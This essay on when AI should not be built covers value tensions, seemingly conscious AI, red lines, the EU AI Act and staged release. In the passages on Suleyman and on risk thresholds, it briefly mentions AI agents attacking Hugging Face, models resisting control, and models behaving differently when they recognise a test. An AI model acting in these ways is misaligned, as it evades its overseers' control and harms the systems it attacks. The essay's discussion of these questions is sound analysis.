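Researchers who study how people use computers often end their papers with "implications for design", which tends to assume that somebody should design something. Eric Baumer and Six Silberman questioned this habit in "When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)" (2011). They proposed three questions, which in paraphrase are:

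1. Could a low-tech approach, or one without technology, work equally well?
2. Would the technology cause more trouble than the situation it is meant to improve?
3. Does the technology solve a version of the problem that suits computers, instead of the problem itself?

A telephone line staffed by volunteers is an obvious alternative to the companion chatbot, although volunteers are scarce and few want to talk at three in the morning. Whether the problem suits a computer is a more awkward question for the company. A computer can supply conversation and measure it in minutes, so the company may be tempted to treat loneliness as a shortage of conversation. But if an old woman is lonely because she has nobody who would miss her, supplying conversation does not solve her problem.

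These questions are easy to ask and do not presuppose a project, but they don't settle the matter automatically. A volunteer phone line might be better for most people and still be useless to someone too shy to call.

### Values that conflict

All these methods help people find the values at stake. Friedman, Kahn and Borning listed about a dozen values that often matter in design, including privacy, autonomy, trust and calmness, but a list does not show which matters most. Suppose the chatbot team scores its options out of ten on two values (the figures are invented).

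| Option | Comfort | Contact with other people |
|---|---|---|
| Warm companion that acts as a friend | 8 | 3 |
| Plain assistant that helps arrange visits | 5 | 6 |
| Companion designed to prolong calls | 5 | 2 |
| No chatbot | 2 | 7 |

Let *w* be the weight the team gives to comfort, so that contact has the weight 1 − *w*. The warm companion beats the plain assistant when

8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) > 5*w* + 6(1 − *w*),

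which means when *w* is more than 0.5. The plain assistant is best when *w* is between 0.25 and 0.5, and building nothing is best when *w* is below 0.25. People who agree on every score can therefore still disagree about whether to build, because they give comfort different weights. The companion designed to prolong calls is worse than the warm companion on both values, so it loses whatever the weights are. Even an unranked list can rule out some designs.

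Asking people how much weight they give each value doesn't fully solve the problem. The old people, their children and the company will probably give different answers, and somebody has to decide whose count. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits (2011) objected that value sensitive design lacks an ethical theory to help with this. A survey can establish what people value, but not whether they are right to. If most residents of a care home wanted the chatbot to report on their neighbours, the team would need some moral reason to refuse.

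In "The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics" (2019), Jess Whittlestone and colleagues responded to the same difficulty by arguing that people should spend less effort on listing shared values and more on stating the tensions between them, cases where it seems necessary to give up one value to get another. In a longer report for the Nuffield Foundation that year, they distinguished three kinds of tension. In true dilemmas, the values conflict by their nature. Dilemmas in practice exist only because of present technology or social arrangements. In false dilemmas, some option serves both values.

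Sorting tensions this way helps a team decide whether to build. If memory and privacy conflict only because phones can't yet run the chatbot without sending data to the company, the team has a reason to wait or to work on making that possible. Waiting won't help if the comfort depends on a false belief. If the chatbot could persuade more people to visit, comfort and contact need not conflict. Whittlestone's approach does not supply the missing weights either, but a company that has to state which value it gave up, and why, is easier to argue with than one that says it respects them all.

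### AI that seems conscious

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, has argued that developers should leave one kind of AI unbuilt although they can build it. Suleyman (2025), in *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, called it "seemingly conscious AI", a system that imitates consciousness so well that people can't tell the difference. His argument has roughly these steps:

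1. Developers can build such a system within two or three years, mostly with existing methods.
2. Many people will believe that it is conscious, and some will campaign for its rights.
3. This will deepen users' delusions and dependence, divide society, and draw concern away from people, animals and the environment.
4. Developers can provide the benefits of AI without the appearance of consciousness.
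5. So they should not build AI that seems conscious.

He called the arrival of such AI "inevitable and unwelcome", so he accepts a form of the inevitability claim but rejects the feasibility claim. He says anyone with a laptop and some cloud credits will be able to make one. An agreement among large companies would therefore not prevent seemingly conscious AI, but could keep it out of the products most people use.

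Step 4 is the weakest. The ingredients Suleyman lists include fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long memory and the freedom to pursue goals, and he says people will find these valuable. He thinks the combination will appear only if someone deliberately engineers it. Francesca Rossi, who works on AI ethics at IBM, disagrees. She points out in an IBM article that developers can add language, memory and empathy because each is useful, and end up with a system that seems conscious. If she is right, developers would have to remove something from a product to avoid building this kind of AI. Suleyman's proposals partly require that. In a passage that Willison quoted, he wrote that AI should not claim to feel shame or jealousy, for example, or say that it suffers. He also suggested deliberate interruptions that remind users what they are talking to. Such reminders would keep the AI honest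 with the lonely old people but make it somewhat less comforting to them.

The opposing view is that AI might be conscious, now or later, and that developers should take the possibility seriously. Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which it uses to train its model Claude, that it is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter morally, and that the question is "live enough to warrant caution". *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026) calls this circular, because Anthropic trains Claude on a text that says its moral status is uncertain, and Claude then expresses that uncertainty. Suleyman also argues that consciousness probably depends on biology.

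Suleyman is right that Claude's statements are poor evidence of an inner life, but denials from a model trained to deny being conscious would be equally poor evidence that it has none. He also writes flatly that AIs are not conscious, while granting that the science is unsettled. If there is a real chance he is wrong, suppressing every sign of consciousness could make it harder for people to notice that they were mistreating an AI. Even so, people who worry about AI welfare have their own reason to oppose systems designed merely to look conscious, since false signs would make real ones harder to recognise.

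Suleyman adds that an AI trained to think it has rights would be harder to control, and asks readers to imagine that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had held that belief. He may be right, but by his own account the agents attacked without it, so the incident is little evidence of what effect such beliefs would have.

In September 2026, his team turned part of this position into a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) opened it to public consultation. Under the code, models should not have rights or legal personhood, and developers should not design them to deceive users or escape human control. A model should leave a task unfinished if finishing it would break the rules. According to Claims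 Journal's *Microsoft Joins AI Firms Calling for Caution With Cutting-Edge Models* (2026), the code appears stricter than OpenAI's and Anthropic's equivalents about making AI seem human and about AI resisting control.

The code is more relevant to whether to build than most published principles are, because it names things Microsoft would give up for the sake of a value. In it, Microsoft rejects the race to an all-purpose superintelligence that could evade its safeguards, and promises useful and safe AI "even if that means compromising on ultimate generality, autonomy or capability". But Suleyman also told Bloomberg, whose report Claims Journal carried, that "there's no flat stop here" and that Microsoft has to keep developing. The promise has also required little sacrifice so far. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI kept it from building powerful general-purpose AI of its own until the two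 renegotiated in 2025, and Microsoft hopes to release models that match the best in 2027. A better test will come if a rival's warmer or more autonomous model starts taking Microsoft's customers.

### Famous problems as benchmarks

Mathematicians raised a question about purpose on 11 September, when 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems a week earlier, according to *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026). The signatories accepted that AI can solve major problems, but objected to companies using such problems as a benchmark, a standard test of how capable a model is.

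The signatories argued that the goal of mathematics is understanding, and that solving problems is a means to it and a sign of it. When a person solved a famous problem, the solution usually contained new ideas, which other mathematicians discussed and simplified for years until a student could learn them from a textbook. A company that wants a good result on a benchmark needs only the solution. The signatories complained that companies often rush to announce solutions without properly explaining their methods or crediting earlier work. They feared that producing true-or-false answers ever faster "could destroy fertile ground" for new ideas.

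In Baumer and Silberman's terms, the companies have solved a version of the problem that suits computers. A program can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether anyone has understood it. The complaint is also a clear example of an objection based on values, since a correct proof harms nobody. The signatories say that AI could also deepen and speed up real mathematical study, so their complaint is not an argument against building AI that can do mathematics.

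More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September, which shows that the worry is widespread among mathematicians. But the declaration contains no evidence that understanding has declined, and the change was probably too recent for anyone to have measured it. The International Mathematical Union had already endorsed an earlier and more consultative statement, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026).

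Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, which builds AI systems for mathematics, gave the opposing view in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argued that what counts as understanding changes. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages that no single person can fully absorb, and mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully digested. Nguyen compared famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which was once a great scientific challenge and is now done by satellite receivers, a change nobody regrets. The comparison only partly supports his argument, because a receiver gives sailors the position they wanted, whereas the signatories say that the answer was never the main thing they wanted.

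M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich whose reply appeared in Proofs and Prompts alongside Nguyen's, agreed with the signatories about understanding but blamed mathematicians as well. He argued that universities and journals have long rewarded people for the number of results they publish, so it is odd to complain when machines become very good at producing them. He also thought it naive to expect companies to share the profession's aims. The economist Joshua Gans was sceptical too. His *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026) compared the loss to that of browsing library shelves, where people used to come across useful books they had not been looking for. Few people browse shelves now that they can search online.

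The mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, questioned the ranking of values in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026). He wrote that some mathematicians solve problems mainly in order to understand, while others seek understanding mainly in order to solve problems. He did not want to tell the second group, which he thinks includes himself, that their temperament is wrong. This weakens the declaration's central premise, since mathematicians themselves do not agree on what mathematics is for.

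Companies could meet some of the objections without giving up the capability. They could hold back a solution until someone has explained the method and credited earlier work, or choose test problems that nobody was using to train students. Solving a problem also may not destroy its value for learning. Gowers recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11, beginning with the case of cubes. He did not know that Euler had proved that case more than 200 years earlier. His attempt failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that later helped him understand polynomials.

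## Absolute prohibitions

An absolute prohibition is a rule against building or using something, whatever the expected benefits. People in AI policy often call it a red line. Someone who thinks no machine should ever decide to kill a person wants this kind of rule, and a more accurate machine will not change their mind. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, promise "never in any circumstances" to develop or stockpile biological weapons, so a government cannot defend a new one by arguing that it would save lives.

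An absolute prohibition rules out a capability however well it works and however much it is needed. Suppose a city plans to rate residents on their general behaviour and house those with the best ratings first. One councillor would refuse as long as the program gets more than one rating in a thousand wrong. She applies a strict risk threshold, which a more accurate program could meet. A colleague would refuse unless the city proved an overwhelming need, for instance that hundreds of families would otherwise sleep in the street. He holds a strong presumption against the program, which good enough evidence could defeat. Only the mayor supports an absolute prohibition. She would refuse even if the program were perfect and the need overwhelming, because she thinks a city should not rate its residents. All three would vote against today's program, so a refusal alone doesn't show which rule somebody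 holds.

A prohibition is absolute if the people applying it may not set it aside, however large the benefits look in a particular case. It can still be narrow or contain exceptions stated beforehand, and a legislature can repeal it.

### Reasons for refusing to weigh

The most direct reason for an absolute prohibition is that some acts wrong a person whatever good they do for others. A "nudifier" program, for example, turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. Someone who believes in rights will say that the pleasure people take in such a picture should not count in its favour, even if the person in it never finds out. This argument is strongest against a program that does nothing else, and is harder to apply to a general image editor, which most people use for harmless things.

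A prohibition can also appeal to someone who judges only by consequences, if the people doing the weighing are likely to do it badly. Suppose a company receives 100 proposals for systems that monitor workers (the figures are invented). Five would each do 10 units of good and the other 95 would each do 10 units of harm. If reviewers approve all the good proposals and a fraction *e* of the harmful ones, the total result is

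50 − 950*e*.

A ban produces 0, so it does better than review if the reviewers approve more than about 5.3 per cent of the harmful proposals. Managers whose bonuses depend on new products could easily approve more than that. If half the proposals were good, however, the total would be 500 − 500*e*, and the ban would do no better even if the reviewers approved everything. This justification therefore works only for practices that are seldom worthwhile.

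Clear rules also help rivals trust each other. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling considered why the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War did not use poison gas against each other. A limit of "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and when, whereas "no gas" is simple. Similarly, if two AI companies promise each other to be careful, each can interpret "careful" to suit itself. But a clear rule helps only if somebody can detect violations. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years.

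### The costs of a fixed rule

Suppose a town bans live face recognition in its streets, and then someone kidnaps a child in front of a camera. The council could add an exception for kidnappings. But the police could use it only if the town had already installed the system, and the system would have to scan everyone who walked past, so the exception would keep most of the surveillance in place.

It can also be hard to tell what a prohibition covers. Software that counts vehicles in drone footage does not itself injure anyone, but an officer can use the count to choose a target, so it is unclear whether a ban on weapons covers the software. The Biological Weapons Convention allows germs for protective and peaceful purposes, so the same flask can be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends. A company with a financial interest in a product will usually argue that it is permitted.

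A prohibition also gives up every benefit of what it bans, including benefits nobody has thought of yet. Many philosophers who believe in rights accept that a right may give way when respecting it would cause a catastrophe, which makes most red lines very strong presumptions rather than absolute bans. This exception matters a lot for face recognition or military AI, but hardly at all for nudifiers, since nobody has described a catastrophe that one would prevent.

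### Weizenbaum on judges and therapists

Weizenbaum came to his view partly through ELIZA, his chatbot, whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. It disturbed him that people confided in it, and that the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues foresaw a computer treating several hundred patients an hour. The computer scientist John McCarthy, meanwhile, asked what judges know that people cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question. His argument in *Computer Power and Human Reason* runs roughly as follows:

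1. A good judge or therapist has to understand another person's situation, and that understanding comes from living a human life.
2. A computer does not live one, so the grounds for its decisions will be alien to human concerns, however intelligent it is.
3. People are owed decisions of this kind on grounds that a human being could accept.
4. So nobody should give these tasks to computers, even if the computers sometimes reach the right decision.

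He also made a weaker claim, that people should not now give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody knows how to make them wise. This is closer to a presumption than an absolute prohibition, because it would no longer apply to a computer that was wise enough, while the stronger claim still would.

Bail is a good test, because programs may already decide it better than judges do. In New York City, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial is supposed to consider the risk that the defendant will miss a court date. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a program to predict this from past cases. In their simulation, following the program could have cut the number of people jailed by up to 42 per cent without any more missed dates. Similarly, Grove and colleagues (2000) compared 136 studies, mostly from medicine and psychology, and found that formulas predicted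 about 10 per cent more accurately than experts on average.

A defendant whom the judge would jail and the program would release might object to Weizenbaum that he would rather go free, even if the program's reasons are alien to humans. If the right to a human judge belongs to the defendant, he should be able to waive it, as American defendants can waive a jury. A rule that he may not waive needs another basis, such as the idea that a community should punish people only through someone who can answer for the punishment. This is plausible for verdicts and sentences, in which a court condemns somebody, but much less so for bail, where the judge mostly has to predict how the defendant will behave.

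The case for an absolute ban on computer therapists is even weaker. In a trial of 210 adults by Heinz and colleagues (2025), symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51 per cent among people with depression who used a therapy chatbot. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so the trial doesn't show that the chatbot is better than a human therapist, but for many patients a waiting list is the only alternative. Patients could reasonably use Weizenbaum's argument to object if an insurer replaced their therapist with a program, but it is a weak reason to refuse the program to someone who knows what it is and wants it.

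### Article 5 of the EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited certain AI practices since 2 February 2025. The table lists its eight original prohibitions and the main words that limit each one, based on the summaries in Modulos' *The EU AI Act Prohibited Practices*.

| Prohibited practice | Main limit |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | It must materially distort behaviour and lead to significant harm |
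| Exploiting people's vulnerabilities | The same |
| Social scoring | It must lead to unjust or disproportionate treatment |
| Predicting who will commit crimes | The prediction must rest solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Scraping images of faces to build recognition databases | The scraping must be untargeted |
| Recognising emotions | Only at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions |
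| Inferring traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation | The system must use biometric data, such as a face |
| Live identification of people in public places | Only for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions such as kidnappings |

Some of these limits still require weighing. To decide whether a social score is prohibited, a regulator must judge whether the treatment was disproportionate. The law firm Freshfields notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, applying Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment. But if a practice clearly falls under a clause, a company can't avoid the prohibition by showing that the practice is profitable or popular.

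Article 5 also restricts selling and using systems much more than building them. The Act exempts systems made solely for scientific research and development, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A company may be able to build a prohibited system in Europe and sell it abroad, and the digital rights network EDRi complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that such exports continue. The clause on scraping comes closest to a rule about development, because it prohibits one way of gathering the material for a face-recognition system.

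### Taking the emotion clause apart

Not all emotion recognition is illegal, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* stresses. A system breaks Article 5(1)(f) only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Someone places it on the EU market, puts it into service there or uses it there.
2. It infers an emotion. Detecting that someone is smiling does not count, but concluding that the person is happy does, according to the trade publication Biometric Update.
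3. It works from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The law firm CMS lists systems that work from written text among those the clause leaves out, along with systems that detect pain or fatigue.
4. The person is at work or in an educational institution.
5. The purpose is neither medical nor related to safety.

A school in the EU that used cameras to detect boredom in pupils' faces would very probably break this rule. But an online language course could use similar software on its customers, and a call centre may analyse the emotions of callers but not of its own staff. These distinctions make more sense if the aim is to protect people who cannot easily leave than if the objection is to the technology itself.

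### The nudifier ban of 2026

In July 2026 the EU adopted two new prohibitions, one on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and one on systems that make child sexual abuse material. In *EU adopts the AI Omnibus*, the consumer organisation BEUC called the change an overdue response to the use of xAI's Grok to generate thousands of sexualised images of women and children. The Commission had not proposed the prohibitions, but the Council and the Parliament both added them during negotiations in March, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

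The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans programs made to create images of people undressed without their consent. One of the politicians who negotiated the law called it an "outright ban" in the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. That is accurate for these programs, but the law is more lenient toward general image generators. If such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, a company may sell the generator only if it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The law also leaves research and development alone, since its preamble says the prohibition "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images.

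The new rules took effect on 2 December. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites still accessible that morning in Germany and Italy. People in the EU had visited the ten sites 6.3 million times in October. A test of ten sites used a picture of a person who does not exist, to avoid harming anyone. None rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude for free. The only site that appeared to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

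The law has applied for only one day, which is too little time to judge it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. But some of the problems will last. The sites ask users to tick a box saying they have consent, and a regulator cannot check from outside whether they do. At least two sites send photographs to a model they label as Qwen, whose weights anyone can download, so closing a site would not remove the capability.

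Enforcement of Article 5 has generally been slow. The rules for enforcing the original prohibitions took effect only on 2 August 2026, 18 months after the prohibitions themselves, according to the European Commission's review of the list. Austria had still not named a responsible authority in December, according to its Green party (Grüne, 2026).

### Systems that cannot work

One argument for the EU's emotion clause was that the technology does not work. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) recounts that the first draft of the Act only required companies to tell people about emotion-recognition systems and protect their data. Civil-society groups objected that this would legitimise a practice with almost no scientific basis. Many of these systems assume that each emotion has a standard facial expression, but a review by Barrett and colleagues (2019) found that people scowl only about 30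 per cent of the time when angry, and that they also scowl for other reasons.

Sharma calls systems of this kind "Impossible AI", meaning AI that is claimed to do something no system could do. No program can detect "criminality" in a face, because no such trait exists. Sexual orientation is real, but critics argue that no feature of the face reveals it. Prohibiting systems because they cannot work avoids the main objection to red lines, since society loses no benefit by giving them up. Sharma also warns that criticism that exaggerates what these systems can do may help to sell them.

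Proving that something is impossible is hard, however. Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski (2018) reported that a program shown photographs of two men from a dating site, one gay and one straight, could pick the gay man 81 per cent of the time. Critics replied that it was probably relying on glasses, facial hair and camera angles. They may well be right, but a government that imprisons people for homosexuality could still use the program's guesses to choose whom to investigate. That danger is a stronger reason to prohibit such a program than doubts about whether it works, and it would remain if the program improved.

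The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the clause on emotion recognition: the weak science, and the unequal power between employers and workers or schools and pupils. The inequality explains the clause's exceptions better, because if no machine can read emotions, a medical purpose will not change that.

A related argument is that nobody has the right to use some systems, even if they work to some extent. In "Against Predictive Optimization" (2024), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan examined programs that predict what individuals will do and help decide how to treat them. They studied eight examples, including tools that predict reoffending, and found that the same seven criticisms applied to all of them. Two of these are that the data often measure the wrong thing, such as arrests instead of crimes, and that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision.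 They concluded that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate" and that developers should have to show otherwise. The presumption is strong, but a developer may still overcome it.

The New York bail program supports the criticism about decisions. The program predicts who will miss a court date, but that does not make jail the best response. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) found that text-message reminders cut missed dates by about a fifth among New Yorkers summoned for minor offences. A developer who compares the program only with a judge overlooks this cheaper and kinder alternative. But judges have some of the same faults as the programs. They also predict badly, and a defendant often cannot find out why a judge distrusted him. The presumption is therefore fair only if human decisions must meet a similar test.

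Doubts of this kind are most useful before a project starts. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) turns them into questions for a team deciding "whether and how" to build a predictive tool. A team that can't identify data measuring the outcome it cares about has a reason to stop, even without a general theory of what machines can't do.

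### Google's four promises

Google's promise about weapons shows what can happen when a company writes its own red lines. In 2017 the company began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter in 2018 saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and some resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then published a set of AI principles, with a list of applications that Google would not "design or deploy". In paraphrase, they were:

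1. technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm, with the qualification that Google would accept a material risk if the benefits substantially outweighed it;
2. weapons, or other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people;
3. surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
4. technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

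The word "design" made Google's list stricter than most published principles, because it covered development as well as deployment. But only the promise about weapons was close to an absolute prohibition. The promise about overall harm required weighing risks against benefits, and the other two depended on disputed norms. Even the promise about weapons had a vague boundary, since Google could have argued that the principal purpose of Maven was to analyse video. Google also wrote in the principles that the list might change.

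The promises had some effect while they lasted. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some certifications the contract required, so the principles may not have been decisive.

Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology in everyday use and that a global competition to lead it was under way. They thought democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Instead of prohibiting certain work outright, the company said it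 would judge case by case whether the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. Its reason resembles the "better us than them" argument and has the same weakness, because companies in any country can say this about themselves.

### The 2026 contract

In April 2026 Google confirmed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified work. More than 580 employees had signed a letter against such a deal; The Next Web reported that the letter was released the day before. The work can include mission planning and weapons targeting, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon*. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* notes that the full contract is classified and that the account of its terms comes from an anonymous source.

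By that account, the Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose". The contract, as The Next Web quotes it, says the models are not meant for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons, including choosing targets, and "should not be used" for either without "appropriate human oversight and control". Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions and must adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

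This wording is much weaker than the 2018 promise. It concerns only how the Pentagon uses the models, and "should not" is weaker than "must not". The phrase about oversight means that the Pentagon may use Gemini in autonomous weapons if it considers the oversight appropriate. The phrase may also apply to domestic surveillance, and the wording omits surveillance of foreigners. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Without the classified text, outsiders cannot tell whether he is right about the law, but Google has no power to enforce the restriction, so it depends on the Pentagon's restraint.

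eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* reports that a Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the "consensus" that nobody should use AI for these purposes without appropriate human oversight. Google still refuses some military work. In February it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. But because the list is gone, nobody outside Google can tell which rule the drone project broke or whether the next project would break it.

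### A prohibition that its author can repeal

Google dropped its list after nearly seven years, when military work had become more attractive and competitors were doing it. In practice the list worked like a high threshold, because a large enough benefit eventually exceeded it. It also did little to build trust between rivals. OpenAI could not safely rely on Google's promise when turning down a military contract if Google could withdraw that promise in a blog post.

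Publishing the list still made a difference. Journalists noticed its removal within hours, and employees could quote the old text when they objected to the new contract. A company that had never made the promise could have signed the same deal with much less explanation. Staff can also leave when a company drops a promise, as some did at Google DeepMind in 2026, but their leaving does not force the company to keep it.

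The EU can repeal its prohibitions too, but doing so is much harder. The law that added the nudifier ban went through a public process of about eight months and needed the agreement of the Parliament and the member states' governments. A company could copy some of this by promising to announce any change to its red lines a year before the change takes effect. It could also write the limits into its contracts in terms it can enforce, although this may lead to conflict with the customer, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows.

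## Permission on conditions

Conditional permission lets a developer build or deploy a capability once stated conditions are met. The decision can change as people learn more, whereas an absolute prohibition settles it before anyone knows how the capability will turn out. Drug companies already work under rules like this, which place the burden of proof on them.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission of the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with the motor car was the dust it raised from untarred roads. By the time people understood what cars did to the air, they had built suburbs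 that were hard to live in without a car.

The dilemma describes a tendency with exceptions. People predicted fraud with cloned voices before it became common, and governments eventually removed lead from petrol although refiners and carmakers relied on it. But anyone deciding whether to build usually has poor information early on, and if they wait, refusing means giving up something that many people already use.

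One response is to predict better. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, Ibo van de Poel (2015) counts value sensitive design and responsible innovation as attempts to do this. He thinks such methods are worth using, but that they will always miss some surprises and can draw attention to thrilling, unlikely scenarios such as "grey goo", the idea that tiny self-copying robots might consume all the matter on the planet. He prefers to introduce a technology gradually, watch what happens, and adjust or stop.

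### New technology as a social experiment

Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass, spectacles with a built-in camera, was experimental in this sense, while a bridge of a familiar design is not. Releasing such a product is an experiment on society whether or not the company admits it, so he adapted the rules for medical experiments on people. He proposed 16 conditions, paraphrased in the table, rather than simply requiring everyone's informed consent. Requiring consent would give each affected person a veto, and the information they would need often doesn't exist yet.

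| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | (1) There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits. (2) Someone monitors the risks while respecting privacy. (3) Those in charge can and will change or stop the experiment. (4) They contain risks as far as is reasonable, (5) scale up deliberately, (6) stay flexible and avoid lock-in, and (7) do not undermine society's resilience. |
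| Doing good | (8) It is reasonable to expect social benefits. (9) Everyone knows who is responsible for what. |
| Respecting autonomy | (10) The people affected know about the experiment, (12) can influence it and (13) can withdraw. (11) Democratically legitimised bodies approve it. |
| Justice | (14) Vulnerable people are left out, specially protected or particularly likely to benefit. (15) Hazards and benefits are fairly shared. (16) Harm is reversible or, failing that, compensated. |

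A hospital that offers voice cloning to 50 patients who have lost their speech could meet nearly all of these conditions. A company that sells the same tool to anonymous customers could not, because the people most at risk are the parents who might get a fake kidnapping call. They are not customers, nobody has told them about the experiment, and they can't withdraw from it.

Van de Poel treats each condition as a duty that a stronger moral reason can override, so two people who accept all 16 may still disagree about a particular release. The conditions concern bringing a technology into society. The first requires developers to exhaust laboratory tests beforehand, which generally means that they have already built the technology.

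Gradual introduction works only if the harm appears while the experiment is small. Suppose a hypothetical chatbot would push one user in 10,000 into a dangerous delusion. In a trial with 1,000 users, the chance of seeing no cases is 0.9999^1000, or about 90 per cent. The company would need about 30,000 users to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. If it tested only 1,000 users and then released the chatbot to 50 million people, about 5,000 of them would be harmed.

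A developer must also be able to stop a deployment. Kroes, in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, treats the ability to stop as part of what makes something a genuine experiment. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that ability, however carefully it monitors the results.

### The parts of a conditional rule

AI companies have turned the general idea into rules with four parts: a capability threshold, a test for it, the safeguards required above it, and a consequence if the safeguards are missing. The table shows an invented rule for a model that can break into computer networks.

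| Part | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model can take over a company's network without human help | It is vague, or the developer moves it |
| Test | Testers give the model ten tries at a simulated network | The test misses an ability the model has |
| Safeguards | Filters block requests for help with attacks, and the weights are secure | They exist but do not work |
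| Consequence | The developer does not release the model | The developer ignores or repeals the rule |

Even the company that wrote a threshold may find it hard to tell when a model has crossed it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from automated AI research was low for the models the company had in mid-July 2026. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had also recently changed its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons, as its *Risk Report* (2026) records. A revised threshold may be better, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company changed it to improve it or because the change was convenient.

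Tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one simulated network, built by Britain's AI Security Institute, in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. A model that succeeds one time in ten would still fail ten attempts in a row about 35 per cent of the time, and a criminal can make far more than ten. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its risk report.

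Safeguards against hacking are particularly difficult because defenders and attackers looking for flaws make much the same requests. A filter strict enough to stop attackers therefore also hinders defenders, and loosening it helps both. The consequence of failing to meet the conditions also depends on the organisation reliably imposing it on itself.

### GPT-2

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to release a language model on conditions. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a piece of text for several fairly coherent paragraphs. In "Better Language Models and Their Implications" (2019), the company said it would withhold the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and abuse. It published only a smaller version with 124 million parameters.

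This became a staged release, in which a developer makes a system available to gradually wider groups, or in gradually stronger versions, while watching for harm. OpenAI published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. It shared the larger models with research partners before publishing them.

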